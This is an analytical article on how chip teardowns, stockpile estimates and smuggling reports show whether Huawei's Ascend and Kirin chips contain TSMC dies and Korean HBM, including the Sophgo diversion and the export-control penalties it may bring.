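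Photographs are more useful for comparing the same block on two chips. The Kirin 9020, which SMIC made on N+2, and the newer Kirin 9030 have nearly the same total area. But a 128-kilobyte cache array shrank by 18%, from 0.0477 mm² on the 9020 to 0.0392 mm² on the 9030, and a processor core with almost the same design shrank by about 22%. Whoever made the 9030, SMIC or another company, used a denser process.

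Geekerwan, a Chinese hardware reviewer, also took apart the Kirin 9050 Pro, the phone chip that Huawei describes as free of US-made components, according to Bùi in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The chip has two stacked dies, and the lower one is mostly cache and input-output circuits, according to Downing (2026) in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. These findings concern the chip's layout, so they neither support nor contradict Huawei's statement about components.

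### Measuring the transistors

To identify the factory, the laboratory measures structures too small for an ordinary microscope. Technicians cut a thin slice out of the die and put it in a transmission electron microscope, which passes a beam of electrons through the slice. They cut slices in two directions because each shows only some of the structures.

A modern transistor carries its current along fins, which are thin upright ridges of silicon. A gate lies across the fins and switches the current on and off. Designers build circuits from standard cells, which are small blocks of transistors. The cells all have the same height and sit side by side in rows. The layers of wiring above them are numbered upwards from M0. The distance from one fin, gate or wire to the next is called the pitch.

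The factory largely fixes the cell height, the gate pitch and the pitches of the lowest wiring layers, and its customers have to design within them. The upper wiring layers are less useful for identifying the factory because they vary from one design to another. The cells, gates and lower wires repeat, so an analyst can reduce the error by measuring across several repeats and dividing by their number.

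Analysts also need a chip of known origin for comparison. SemiAnalysis used the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor designed by the Taiwanese company MediaTek. TSMC makes it on N6, a refined version of its 7 nm process. The table compares the three processes using Ahmad and Wagner's figures, with some values calculated from the percentage differences they give.

| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
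|---|---|---|---|
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| M0 wire pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 wire pitch | about 42 nm | 38 nm | about 57 nm |
| M1 wires per gate | 3 for every 2 | 3 for every 2 | 1 for every 1 |

No single row is enough to identify a process. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, and N+2 and N6 have about the same M0 pitch. The cell heights of N+3 and N6 differ by only 5%, and measurement error can be larger than that. SemiAnalysis measured one wiring layer of the Helio chip at about 43 nm when it expected about 40, and attributed the difference to sparse wiring at the spot it had cut. TSMC also offers a second set of N6 cells for faster circuits, with three fins per transistor instead of two. A laboratory that compared those with SMIC's two-fin cells could reach the wrong conclusion.

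The M1 row is the most helpful for telling N+3 from N6. The pitch is 38 nm on N+3 and 57 nm on N6, a gap far too big to be a measurement error. An analyst can also count the wires per gate without knowing the exact scale of the image. N+3 has three wires for every two gates, but TSMC used the same ratio on several processes, including N7+, which it used for the original Ascend 910.

SemiAnalysis's density figures follow from the first two rows. Cell height times gate pitch is 12,996 nm² for N+3 and 13,680 nm² for N6, so the same circuit takes up 5% less area on N+3. The published densities, 113.4 and 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre, also differ by about 5%. For N+2 the product is 15,876 nm², so a circuit is about 18% smaller on N+3 than on N+2, close to the shrinkage in the die photographs.

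The analysts had no reference chip for N+3, and SMIC had not published a roadmap for it, so they could only show that the chip didn't match other companies' processes and that it resembled SMIC's earlier process, N+2. The Kirin 9030 has the same 44 nm M3 pitch as N+2, and its two thick top wiring layers also have the same pitches. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had reached the same conclusion from its own measurements six months earlier. The two firms compete for customers, and SemiAnalysis's article disparages TechInsights at some length, so their agreement is good evidence.

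A slice can still be misread. SemiAnalysis looked for other kinds of logic cell in the graphics unit and found rows with three fins of one polarity and five of the other, which looked like a strange new design. A chemical analysis showed that the cut had missed the logic and gone through the memory next to it. Ahmad and Wagner also warn that their fin measurements come from a handful of cuts and that the absolute numbers are approximate.

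A match identifies a process, which more than one company may run. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. A die from Hua Hong might look just like one from SMIC. Either would pass the wafer test, but anyone using teardowns to estimate SMIC's output would have to account for dies made by Hua Hong.

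The slices also show little about the factory's machines. Lithography machines print a chip's patterns with light, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer lines in one pass. The export controls keep those machines out of China. A factory without them can print a coarse pattern and then split each line in two, and then in two again. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC made the Kirin's fins this way, since a printed pattern with a pitch of 128 nm, split twice, gives the 32 nm pitch that it measured. But it says its slices can only show how many times a factory split the lines, and it doesn't attribute any layer to EUV on that evidence. The slices are even less able to show which company built the machine, so a teardown is of little use for the continuity test.

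### What TechInsights found in the Ascend 910B

The first accelerator findings came out in October 2024 through unnamed people, because TechInsights had not made its report public. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that the firm had taken apart "at least one" of Huawei's best accelerators and found a 910B chip made by TSMC. Freifeld's *Exclusive-TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (2024) reported that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings to customers, and that TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. Freifeld's source would not name the product and said only that the TSMC chip was one of the chips in a multi-chip system. A second source identified it as the 910B in The Japan Times (2024) version of the story.

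It is harder to tell TSMC's work from SMIC's in this chip than in the Kirin 9030. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a common view that SMIC's N+2 closely copies N7, TSMC's original 7 nm process. A careful laboratory should still be able to tell the two processes apart. N6 mostly kept N7's dimensions, so the table is a fair guide to both N7 and N6. In the table, N+2 differs from N6 by about 10% in gate pitch and by much more in M1. Outsiders can't check which measurements TechInsights relied on.

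TSMC's response is better evidence than what is publicly known about the microscope work. The company could compare the die with its production records and had strong reason to deny a false finding, but it reported the matter to the US government instead. It said publicly that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not produced any chips "via TSMC" since the 2020 rules took effect, and that it "has never launched the 910B chip". The second claim can only mean that there was no formal launch, because the Chinese company iFlytek had unveiled a server with the chip in August 2023 and Baidu had ordered more than 1,000 of the chips that year. The first claim and TSMC's statement could both be literally true if another company had ordered the dies and passed them on.

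The teardown couldn't show whether that had happened. Bloomberg reported at the time that nobody knew how or when Huawei had obtained the dies. One innocent explanation was that they came from the TSMC chips Huawei had stockpiled before the 2020 cutoff. Huawei was still using one of those chips in a laptop released in late 2023. Evidence from outside the laboratory established that an intermediary called Sophgo had ordered Ascend dies from TSMC.

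### What TechInsights found in the Ascend 910C

A 910C contains two 910B dies, so the first finding raised the question of who made the 910C's parts. On 3 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found foreign parts in "multiple samples", this time citing an on-the-record statement from the firm. TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies. It also found HBM2E from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another, but didn't give the exact number of samples.

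Bloomberg collected replies from three of the four companies. TSMC said that the dies appeared to be of the kind TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die", and that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. This comes close to confirming that TSMC made the dies. It also suggests that they are not recent, but only on TSMC's word, because the published findings don't show when they were made.

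The memory makers confirmed less. SK Hynix repeated that it had stopped dealing with Huawei in 2020. Samsung said it complied with the US rules and had no business relationships with the entities named in them. Both statements are about dealings with Huawei, and neither company denied making the memory. A distributor or another chip company could have bought the stacks and resold them. Bloomberg said it was unclear when and how Huawei got them. Huawei did not respond, but that week was a public holiday in China.

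The samples pass the designer test and fail both the wafer test and the component test.

### How much a few samples can show

If Huawei said that every 910C was made entirely in China, finding a TSMC die in just one would disprove the claim. But a teardown can't prove such a claim, and it is poor evidence of how many chips are built the same way.

If a share *p* of all 910Cs have TSMC dies and a laboratory opens *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* have TSMC dies is *p*ⁿ. If the laboratory opens two and both have TSMC dies, *p* could be as low as 22%, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 5%, a common threshold for dismissing a result as luck. If it opens three and all have TSMC dies, the lowest plausible share is 37%, and with ten it is 74%. The same arithmetic also applies to a claim that a chip is domestic. If all ten samples turned out to be wholly Chinese, up to 26% of the rest could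 still contain foreign parts.

Even those figures are too generous, because they hold only if the chips were picked at random. A laboratory tests whatever chips it can get, and several from one reseller may all come from the same batch. Finding Samsung memory stacks in one sample and SK Hynix stacks in another shows that Huawei used both suppliers, but not whether the split was even or 95 to 5.

Companies also change suppliers without changing the product's name. Two buyers of the same Mate 80 model with 16 GB, for example, could get memory from different countries. A 910C from 2026 could likewise have different dies from the ones TechInsights received in 2025, and Bloomberg noted that Huawei was already trying to have local partners make more of the dies. A claim about a particular shipment of accelerators therefore needs a teardown of a chip from that shipment, or at least of one with a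 close date code.

Teardowns identify the foreign parts in Ascend chips. To work out how many of the chips contain those parts, analysts also need estimates of stockpiles and factory output.

### Paid reports and the Ascend 950

The laboratories sell their analyses. TechInsights released its first 910C analyses to subscribers with early access, and others can ask for a price through its page *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*. It has also sold at least three studies of the Kirin 9030 family. The latest, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, reconstructs how SMIC made the chip layer by layer, but its public page lists only the kinds of measurement, without the numbers.

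SemiAnalysis publishes more for free. The measurements in the table above come from the free part of its article, but only paying readers can see its analysis of materials and its full study of the package. It plans to keep publishing free teardowns of consumer chips and to concentrate on data-centre chips for its major clients. That may explain why the gate pitch of a Huawei phone processor is public, while the public evidence on the 910B and 910C consists of press reports and the companies' replies.

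A firm that sells reports benefits from striking discoveries, so a finding that nobody outside the firm can check calls for some caution. But the firm would also lose customers if a chipmaker showed it was wrong. TSMC was in a position to do that in 2024 and again in 2025, and did not dispute the finding either time.

Nobody appears to have published a teardown of any Ascend 950 as of early December 2026, although Huawei launched the 950PR in March. According to TrendForce, the chip uses memory that Huawei developed itself, called HiBL 1.0. Even if Huawei designed the memory, a factory in another country could have made the dies. In June, SemiAnalysis mentioned future teardowns of Ascend chips without giving a date. When a 950 teardown appears, the first things to look for are the markings on the memory dies themselves and the M1 pitch of the logic die. A pitch of about 38 or 42 nm, along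 with the matching cell height, would point to SMIC.

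## Counting the foreign dies and memory bought before the cutoff

Analysts estimate how many Ascend chips contain foreign parts by working out how many of those parts Huawei acquired and how many it has used. Most of these parts came from two stocks. One is about 2.9 million logic dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, another Chinese company. The other is about 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, that Chinese buyers bought before the US memory rule took full effect on 31 December 2024.

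### How TSMC came to make Ascend dies

TSMC made a 7 nm AI die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, despite US controls on Huawei and on powerful AI processors for China. The die matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report that Claims Journal (2025) republished. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo.

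Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company, while Reuters calls it a design company. The order should have looked more suspicious if Sophgo was a shell, because a working chip designer has ordinary reasons to buy 7 nm wafers.

In its annual report for 2025, TSMC argues that a contract manufacturer can't see where its customers' chips end up, and that export controls often depend on performance features a manufacturer may be unable to verify for itself. Its report for 2024 includes only the first point. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, told Reuters that the design was plainly for AI. In his view, TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, especially given the risk that Huawei would end up with it.

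Heim has the better argument. The 910B die covers about 666 mm², not far below the largest size a factory can print, and TSMC didn't need to ask the customer how big it was. That size was a good reason to ask more questions, though it didn't prove that the chip needed a licence, because a die that large could also be a server processor or a network switch.

The affair became public in October 2024. On the 18th, Fortune (2024), citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the US Commerce Department was in the early stages of investigating TSMC's work for Huawei. News of TechInsights' 910B teardown followed within days. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities that one customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity", and it stopped shipping to Sophgo. Neither annual report names the customer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and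 Huawei denied having produced chips through TSMC since 2020.

In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. Sophgo's denial is hard to believe given that TSMC stopped supplying it and the US government blacklisted it. How the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei is still not public.

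### The response to the affair

The main US response was the foundry rule of January 2025, which presumes that dies made at 16/14 nm or below are restricted. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the rule no longer worked properly. She pointed out that it doesn't itself require anyone to get a licence. It relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, and the government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. Factories could therefore make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries, and Warren wrote that this brought back the circumstances in which Huawei got its dies.

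That comparison is loose because Sophgo was based in China, where the licence requirement never lapsed. The gap that Warren describes could help a front company in Singapore or Malaysia, but it would not have made Sophgo's order legal.

TSMC became more cautious after the rule of 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the company would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Most Chinese designers would then have to use 28 nm and 40 nm processes. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) adds that chip factories can no longer rely on the customer's specifications to judge a design's performance. If TSMC's account of its difficulties is right, the Sophgo order got through because TSMC relied on those specifications.

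### The fine that TSMC may still face

In April 2025 two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so the $1 billion figure is consistent with the estimate of $500 million in transactions. Taiwan's economy minister said his ministry knew of no fine, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*.

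Eight days after the Reuters report, Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", though nobody had announced such a fine. They also wrongly called the sum only twice TSMC's profit. Half of it, $500 million, is their estimate of what Huawei paid for the wafers, so TSMC's profit on them must have been smaller.

To give a rough range, the table shows what TSMC would pay on $500 million of wafers if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same ratio of penalty to sales as in other export cases.

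| Company | Goods shipped to | Value of the goods | Penalty | Same ratio applied to $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Huawei | over $1.1 billion | $300 million | about $136 million |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | SMIC | about $126 million | $252 million | $1 billion |
| Bosch, June 2026 | Huawei | about $72 million | $36 million | about $250 million |

The Bosch figures come from BIS (2026) and the Seagate figures from Reuters. A billion dollars would be the legal maximum. Applied Materials had to pay the maximum in its own case, but Bosch and Seagate did not. Companies usually pay less when they report a problem and cooperate, as TSMC says it has done. BIS has not published its own valuation of the Sophgo order.

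The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced any penalty against TSMC by early December 2026. Indirect evidence supports this for parts of that period. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a law firm's note from February, ranks that penalty as the second-highest in the bureau's history. If TSMC had already paid a billion dollars, Applied Materials would have been third, behind TSMC and Seagate. TSMC's 2025 annual report, published in 2026, describes continuing cooperation with the authorities and lists a patent dispute as the company's only material legal proceeding. Warren's July letter cites the Reuters report about a possible fine and doesn't mention a settlement.

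A settlement would be politically awkward for both sides. When news of the fine broke, TSMC had just promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and Taiwan was about to negotiate tariffs with Washington. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had told senators in February 2025 that the reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei were "a huge concern".

### The older, legal stock of TSMC chips

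Some reports mistakenly count the Sophgo dies, which were acquired illegally, among the TSMC chips that Huawei legally stockpiled before the September 2020 cutoff.

The dates almost completely rule out the possibility that the TSMC dies in the 910B and 910C were bought before the cutoff. TSMC's reply to the 910C teardown implies that the company supplied this die until about October 2024, four years after its last legal deliveries to Huawei.

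The original Ascend 910, from 2019, has a smaller die than those in the 910B and 910C, and TSMC was allowed to make it for Huawei at the time. A seller who describes a TSMC die as pre-sanctions stock could be telling the truth if the chip is an original 910, but almost certainly isn't if it is a 910B or 910C.

### How many chips 2.9 million dies can make

Heim told Reuters that TSMC had made "nearly three million chips" matching Sophgo's design, and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number in September 2025 at more than 2.9 million dies. Heim's "chips" are also dies. By SemiAnalysis's reckoning the dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs:

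800,000 × 1 + 1,050,000 × 2 = 2,900,000

That makes 1.85 million finished accelerators. If Huawei had used all the dies in 910Cs, it would have made 1.45 million. Both figures assume no dies were lost in packaging. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Ascend chips, the 1.85 million would fall to 640,000 910Bs and 840,000 910Cs.

At $500 million for 2.9 million dies, each die cost about $170. The two dies that determine whether a 910C passes the wafer test therefore cost less than $350 together.

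Huawei could have made nearly all its recent accelerators from this stock. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest were all 910Bs, the two years' shipments contain 507,000 + 152,000 + 2 × 653,000 = 1,965,000 dies. At the 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have needed about 2.46 million. About 440,000 of the TSMC dies would be left over, even if SMIC had supplied none.

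SMIC did supply some dies, so more of the TSMC dies may be left. But some TSMC dies probably went into 910Bs before 2024, since Chinese customers were already buying the chip in 2023. The arithmetic shows only that there were enough TSMC dies for the chips. Patel and colleagues go further in their April 2025 article, writing that TSMC made the dies for the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs. They add that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired samples and found TSMC dies in every one. They don't say how many samples there were, so it's hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

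### Thirteen million stacks of memory

With the 16 GB stacks that Huawei mostly used, the 910B and 910C need four stacks of HBM per logic die.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks before the controls took full effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. The remaining 1.6 million came through other suppliers and routes, and presumably include the SK Hynix memory that TechInsights found in one 910C.

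Samsung must have begun most of the 7 million stacks well before the announcement, because it can't have made that many from scratch in a month. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator that uses it. The press had been reporting the planned restrictions for months, so Samsung had time to prepare. It also had few other buyers, having failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators.

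Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks, so the agreement between the two firms is not an independent check. Elsewhere in its analysis, it puts the stockpile more loosely at "more than 10 million".

Huawei's stocks of memory and dies were closely matched. To use up 2.9 million dies, it needed 11.6 million HBM stacks. Epoch AI assumes that it received 80% of the 13 million, or 10.4 million. On that assumption, Huawei had slightly too little memory even before counting any dies from SMIC, and each SMIC die made the shortage worse. The Chinese government's requests in the 2025 trade talks are consistent with a memory shortage. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

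### Which purchases broke the rules

Chinese companies other than Huawei could legally buy Samsung's HBM until the end of 2024, so the December rush was legal under the memory rule, even though the buyers were acting only to get ahead of the rule. A Chinese designer that bought stacks on 30 December and put them in its own accelerator a year later broke no US rule by buying them.

The extra month in the HBM rule made no difference for Huawei, because the 2020 rule already covered the memory it bought. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung sold the memory to Chinese customers who then passed it on to Huawei. If so, the first sale may have been legal while the transfer to Huawei was not. Whether Samsung did anything wrong would depend on what it knew about its customers' plans.

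If Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, about 10.4 million reached it in breach of the older restrictions, and other Chinese companies could lawfully have bought the remaining 2.6 million. Calling the whole stockpile either "legal" or "smuggled" is misleading.

The Sophgo dies are a simpler case because no grace period applied to them. TSMC needed a licence to make them for Huawei, and on Heim's reading of the design, it would have needed one even if Sophgo had kept every die.

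How a foreign part was obtained doesn't affect whether a chip is domestic. A Korean memory stack fails the component test whether it was bought legally or smuggled. The method does affect how likely the supply is to return, because buyers can rush to beat a deadline only once, while a front company that gets caught can be replaced.

### How much memory was left for 2026

Epoch AI calculates the remaining stock by subtracting what Huawei's earlier production used from what Huawei received. It adjusts for packaging losses, because a failed package wastes the memory inside it.

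| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that reached Huawei | 13 million stacks × 16 GB × 80% | 166.4 million GB |
| Used in 910Bs | 300,000 × 64 GB ÷ 0.8 | 24.0 million GB |
| Used in 910Cs | 610,000 × 128 GB ÷ 0.8 | 97.6 million GB |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 166.4 − 24.0 − 97.6 | 44.8 million GB |
| Needed for each further 910C | 128 GB ÷ 0.8 | 160 GB |
| Further 910Cs possible | 44.8 million ÷ 160 | 280,000 |

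Epoch AI's estimate of 910Cs in 2026 is higher, at 430,000, because it assumes that the use of smuggled memory in 2025 left some of the stockpile for later.

The stockpile has to go into older chips because it consists largely of HBM2E in 16 GB stacks, while the 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT needs four 24 GB stacks of faster memory. SemiAnalysis's larger figure of 1.6 million 910Cs from the same 13 million stacks holds only if Huawei gets all of the memory and there are no packaging losses. With Epoch AI's two adjustments, the whole stockpile would have made 1.04 million 910Cs.

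The result of 280,000 chips is sensitive to Huawei's assumed share of the stacks because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have started with 145.6 million GB and had 24 million left, enough for 150,000 more 910Cs. With a 90% share, it would have started with 187.2 million GB and could have made 410,000 more. Changing the share by ten percentage points in either direction therefore changes the result by 130,000 chips, or almost half.

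The 80% is an assumption. Epoch AI uses the same percentage for smuggled memory, on the grounds that it is Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production. Huawei's share of a month of panic buying could easily have been different. But if the other inputs are right, it was at least about 58%, because with less Huawei would not have had enough memory for the chips that Epoch AI thinks it had already made.

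The packaging yield matters as much as the share, because the calculation depends only on their product. Changing the yield to 70% or 90% gives the same 150,000 and 410,000. The next table varies both, with results rounded to the nearest 10,000.

| Huawei's share of the stacks | 70% packaging yield | 80% packaging yield | 90% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40,000 | 150,000 | 260,000 |
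| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 260,000 | 410,000 | 560,000 |

The size of the original stockpile is also uncertain. With the share and yield both at 80%, adding or removing a million stacks changes the result by 80,000 chips. If the stockpile were only 10 million stacks, Huawei would have had enough left for 40,000 910Cs.

### When the stocks were expected to run out

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year and the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that enough memory remained at the start of 2026 for 280,000 more 910Cs, and assumed that Huawei would use up both the memory and the dies during the year.

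The two forecasts for memory are closer than they look. Epoch AI subtracts only the chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, because it dates the stockpile to the last few months of 2024. But SemiAnalysis's 13 million stacks may include some that arrived earlier in the year, and Huawei would have used some of those in its 2024 production. Subtracting all the shipments that SemiAnalysis reports for 2024 and 2025, while keeping Epoch AI's other assumptions, leaves enough memory at the end of 2025 for only about 60,000 910Cs, so the stockpile would run out close to when SemiAnalysis forecasts. The disagreement may therefore be about when the stacks arrived, and neither firm gives a month-by-month count.

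Patel and colleagues also predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million. Half of those chips are 950PRs, which don't use HBM, so the higher estimate doesn't mean that the memory lasted much longer than expected.

Less is known about the dies. If Huawei had memory for 280,000 more 910Cs, it would have needed 560,000 working logic dies for them, or 700,000 to allow for packaging losses. The 440,000 TSMC dies left over in the earlier calculation would cover more than 60% of that, and SMIC could make the rest. The nine-month forecast depends on how quickly Huawei switched to SMIC's dies, which can't be determined from the shipment totals.

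No outsider has counted Huawei's stocks of foreign dies and memory, so the dates when they run out are still model estimates. A teardown could prove an estimate wrong. If a laboratory found a TSMC die and Samsung HBM2E in a 910C packaged in late 2026, it would know that Huawei still had some of both then. Finding an SMIC die would be much weaker evidence that the TSMC dies had run out, because Huawei can use both kinds at once. The memory in a 910C made in 2026 is easier to predict, because Epoch AI matches all of that year's 910C production with foreign HBM. A buyer should therefore assume that the chip fails the component test, whoever made its logic dies.

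## Foreign parts that still arrive after the cutoff

By late 2026 Huawei had probably used up most of its stockpiled foreign memory. To make more Ascend chips with Korean HBM, it would need stacks that reached China after the controls took full effect on 31 December 2024. Analysts and journalists have reported such deliveries since early 2025, but their evidence is weaker than it is for the stockpile.

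The 910C teardown doesn't show whether foreign memory still arrives after the cutoff, because the older-generation memory that Bloomberg reported could have come from the stockpile. Finding a Samsung or SK Hynix stack made in 2025 or later in an Ascend chip would be much better evidence that it does.

### The allegations about CoAsia and Faraday

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues accused CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's sole HBM distributor in Greater China, of shipping HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese company that helps others design chips. They said Faraday had the memory packaged with a cheap 16 nm logic die and sent the packages to China, where buyers removed the memory. They considered the shipments technically legal under the HBM rule's exemption for memory packaged with a processor, but that exemption may not apply here.

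The public evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which shot up just after the controls began. Patel and colleagues called this "no coincidence".

TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* reports that Faraday denied breaching the export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that recovering HBM from a package in this way was impossible. TechRadar's article includes no reply from CoAsia.

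In its replies, Faraday never denied shipping packages containing HBM to China. Its statement about Huawei would also be true if another Chinese company had bought the packages and passed the memory on, as happened with the Sophgo dies. Wang's technical point is probably too strong, because people in the trade have since described workshops recovering memory like this, though they ruin many of the stacks.

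By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this flow had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. They credited their own warnings, given privately in January and published later, and added that there could be other sources. AI Frontiers' statement in February 2026 that the flow had stopped repeats their judgement and isn't a separate finding.

The timing supports the allegation. A general boom in memory sales could explain why CoAsia's revenue rose but not why it fell again, since demand for memory was still growing. But an honest customer might have left because of the publicity. The revenue figures are fair evidence that something unusual passed through CoAsia in early 2025 but weak evidence that Huawei received it, because they don't show what CoAsia sold or who ended up with it.

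### The report about the Ascend 960DT

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* was the next major report, published in November 2026. According to Stan's summary, Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix because Chinese memory makers couldn't produce enough HBM. It had also asked some customers to find the memory themselves. The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and others familiar with the company's supply chain.

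It described broadly the same method as the CoAsia allegation, in which memory enters China attached to weak processors. This time the middleman was a smuggler with his own chip design firm, and the memory was the newer HBM3E. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year.

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules. Their replies are compatible with its report, as was the case with the 910C teardown.

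Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that The Information's report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The Information itself said the extent of the smuggling was unclear. Later articles elsewhere mostly retell the report, so they don't corroborate it.

Because of this objection, the report can't be used to estimate a quantity. The objection is weaker against the claim that a trade exists, because dealers know whether they are buying and selling memory, and few smugglers would agree to be named. The reliability of the claim about the 960DT depends on who made it. A customer would know first-hand what Huawei had said, but a dealer might be repeating gossip that helps keep prices up.

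Even if Huawei did say it, it was describing a plan. Huawei's 2025 roadmap puts the 960 generation in late 2027, so no laboratory can check the finished chip yet, and Huawei could switch to Chinese memory if its suppliers improve quickly. The plan is technically plausible. Eight stacks of HBM3E, at 36 GB and about 1.2 TB/s each, would provide the 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s on the roadmap, as would eight stacks of Chinese memory of the same standard.

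The price could have risen because less memory was getting through, or because buyers needed more as their stockpiles ran down. At the broker's price, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that the whole chip sells for around $20,000. The eight stacks in a 960DT would cost $32,000. Huawei therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a legal one, to leave buying the memory to its customers.

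Memory supplied by customers would also make the tests harder to apply. Two 960DTs could have different memory depending on who ordered them, so a teardown of one would not show what memory is in the other. The component test gives the same result whoever pays for the memory, but the cost-share test could be very misleading if it counted only Huawei's costs. If the customer bought the Korean memory for the invented chip separately, the domestic share would rise from 55% to 100% without any change to the chip.

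### Turning revenue into a number of chips

Neither allegation includes a quantity, so Epoch AI estimated one from the two companies' monthly revenue filings. It treated any revenue above a baseline as sales of diverted memory, converted that revenue to gigabytes at $15 per GB, and assumed, as it did for the stockpile, that 80% of the memory goes to Huawei. Its estimate for 2026 is enough memory for 80,000 of the 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT.

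The calculation has the form:

chips = (excess revenue ÷ price per GB) × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ GB per chip

Working backwards from 80,000 chips, and assuming the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, the excess revenue comes to about $180 million:

($180 million ÷ $15) × 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 96 = 80,000

At $30 per GB, the same revenue means half as much memory and half as many chips. The last row of the table uses the Shenzhen broker's price and assumes a unit holds 24 GB.

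| Price per GB | Memory diverted | Memory reaching Huawei | Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 12 million GB | 9.6 million GB | 80,000 |
| $30 | 6 million GB | 4.8 million GB | 40,000 |
| $167 | 1.1 million GB | 0.9 million GB | 7,200 |

The last row is an extreme case because it uses the broker's price, which also has to cover the smugglers' profits and the stacks they ruin. The calculation needs the price that the distributors charged. For 2025, $15 per GB looks reasonable, since it makes a 24 GB stack worth $360, in line with the "several hundred dollars" that the broker remembered. AI Frontiers values the 7 million Samsung stacks that Chinese companies rushed to buy in December 2024 at over $1 billion, or at least $9 per GB if each held 16 GB. For 2026, $30 may well be closer than $15, given the steep rise in the street price.

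Epoch AI makes a similar estimate for 2025, and it expects Huawei to make 150,000 910Cs in 2026 with the stockpiled memory it saved in 2025. Doubling the price would halve this to 75,000. Together, the two changes would reduce Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production by about 8%, from 1.5 million chips to 1,385,000. The estimate of smuggling is therefore very uncertain, but the total depends much less on it than on the memory that Huawei could get in China.

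Revenue is another weak point in the estimate, besides price. Patel and colleagues thought revenues had returned to normal by September 2025, and at normal revenue the method gives no smuggling. An estimated flow in 2026 therefore requires either that revenue rose again or that Epoch AI carried the earlier flow forward, and Epoch AI doesn't make clear which.

Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E in both years, but the original allegation was about HBM2E, which is too slow for the 950DT. If the 2026 stacks were HBM2E, Huawei would have to use them in 910Cs, and 9.6 million GB would be enough for 60,000 of those chips.

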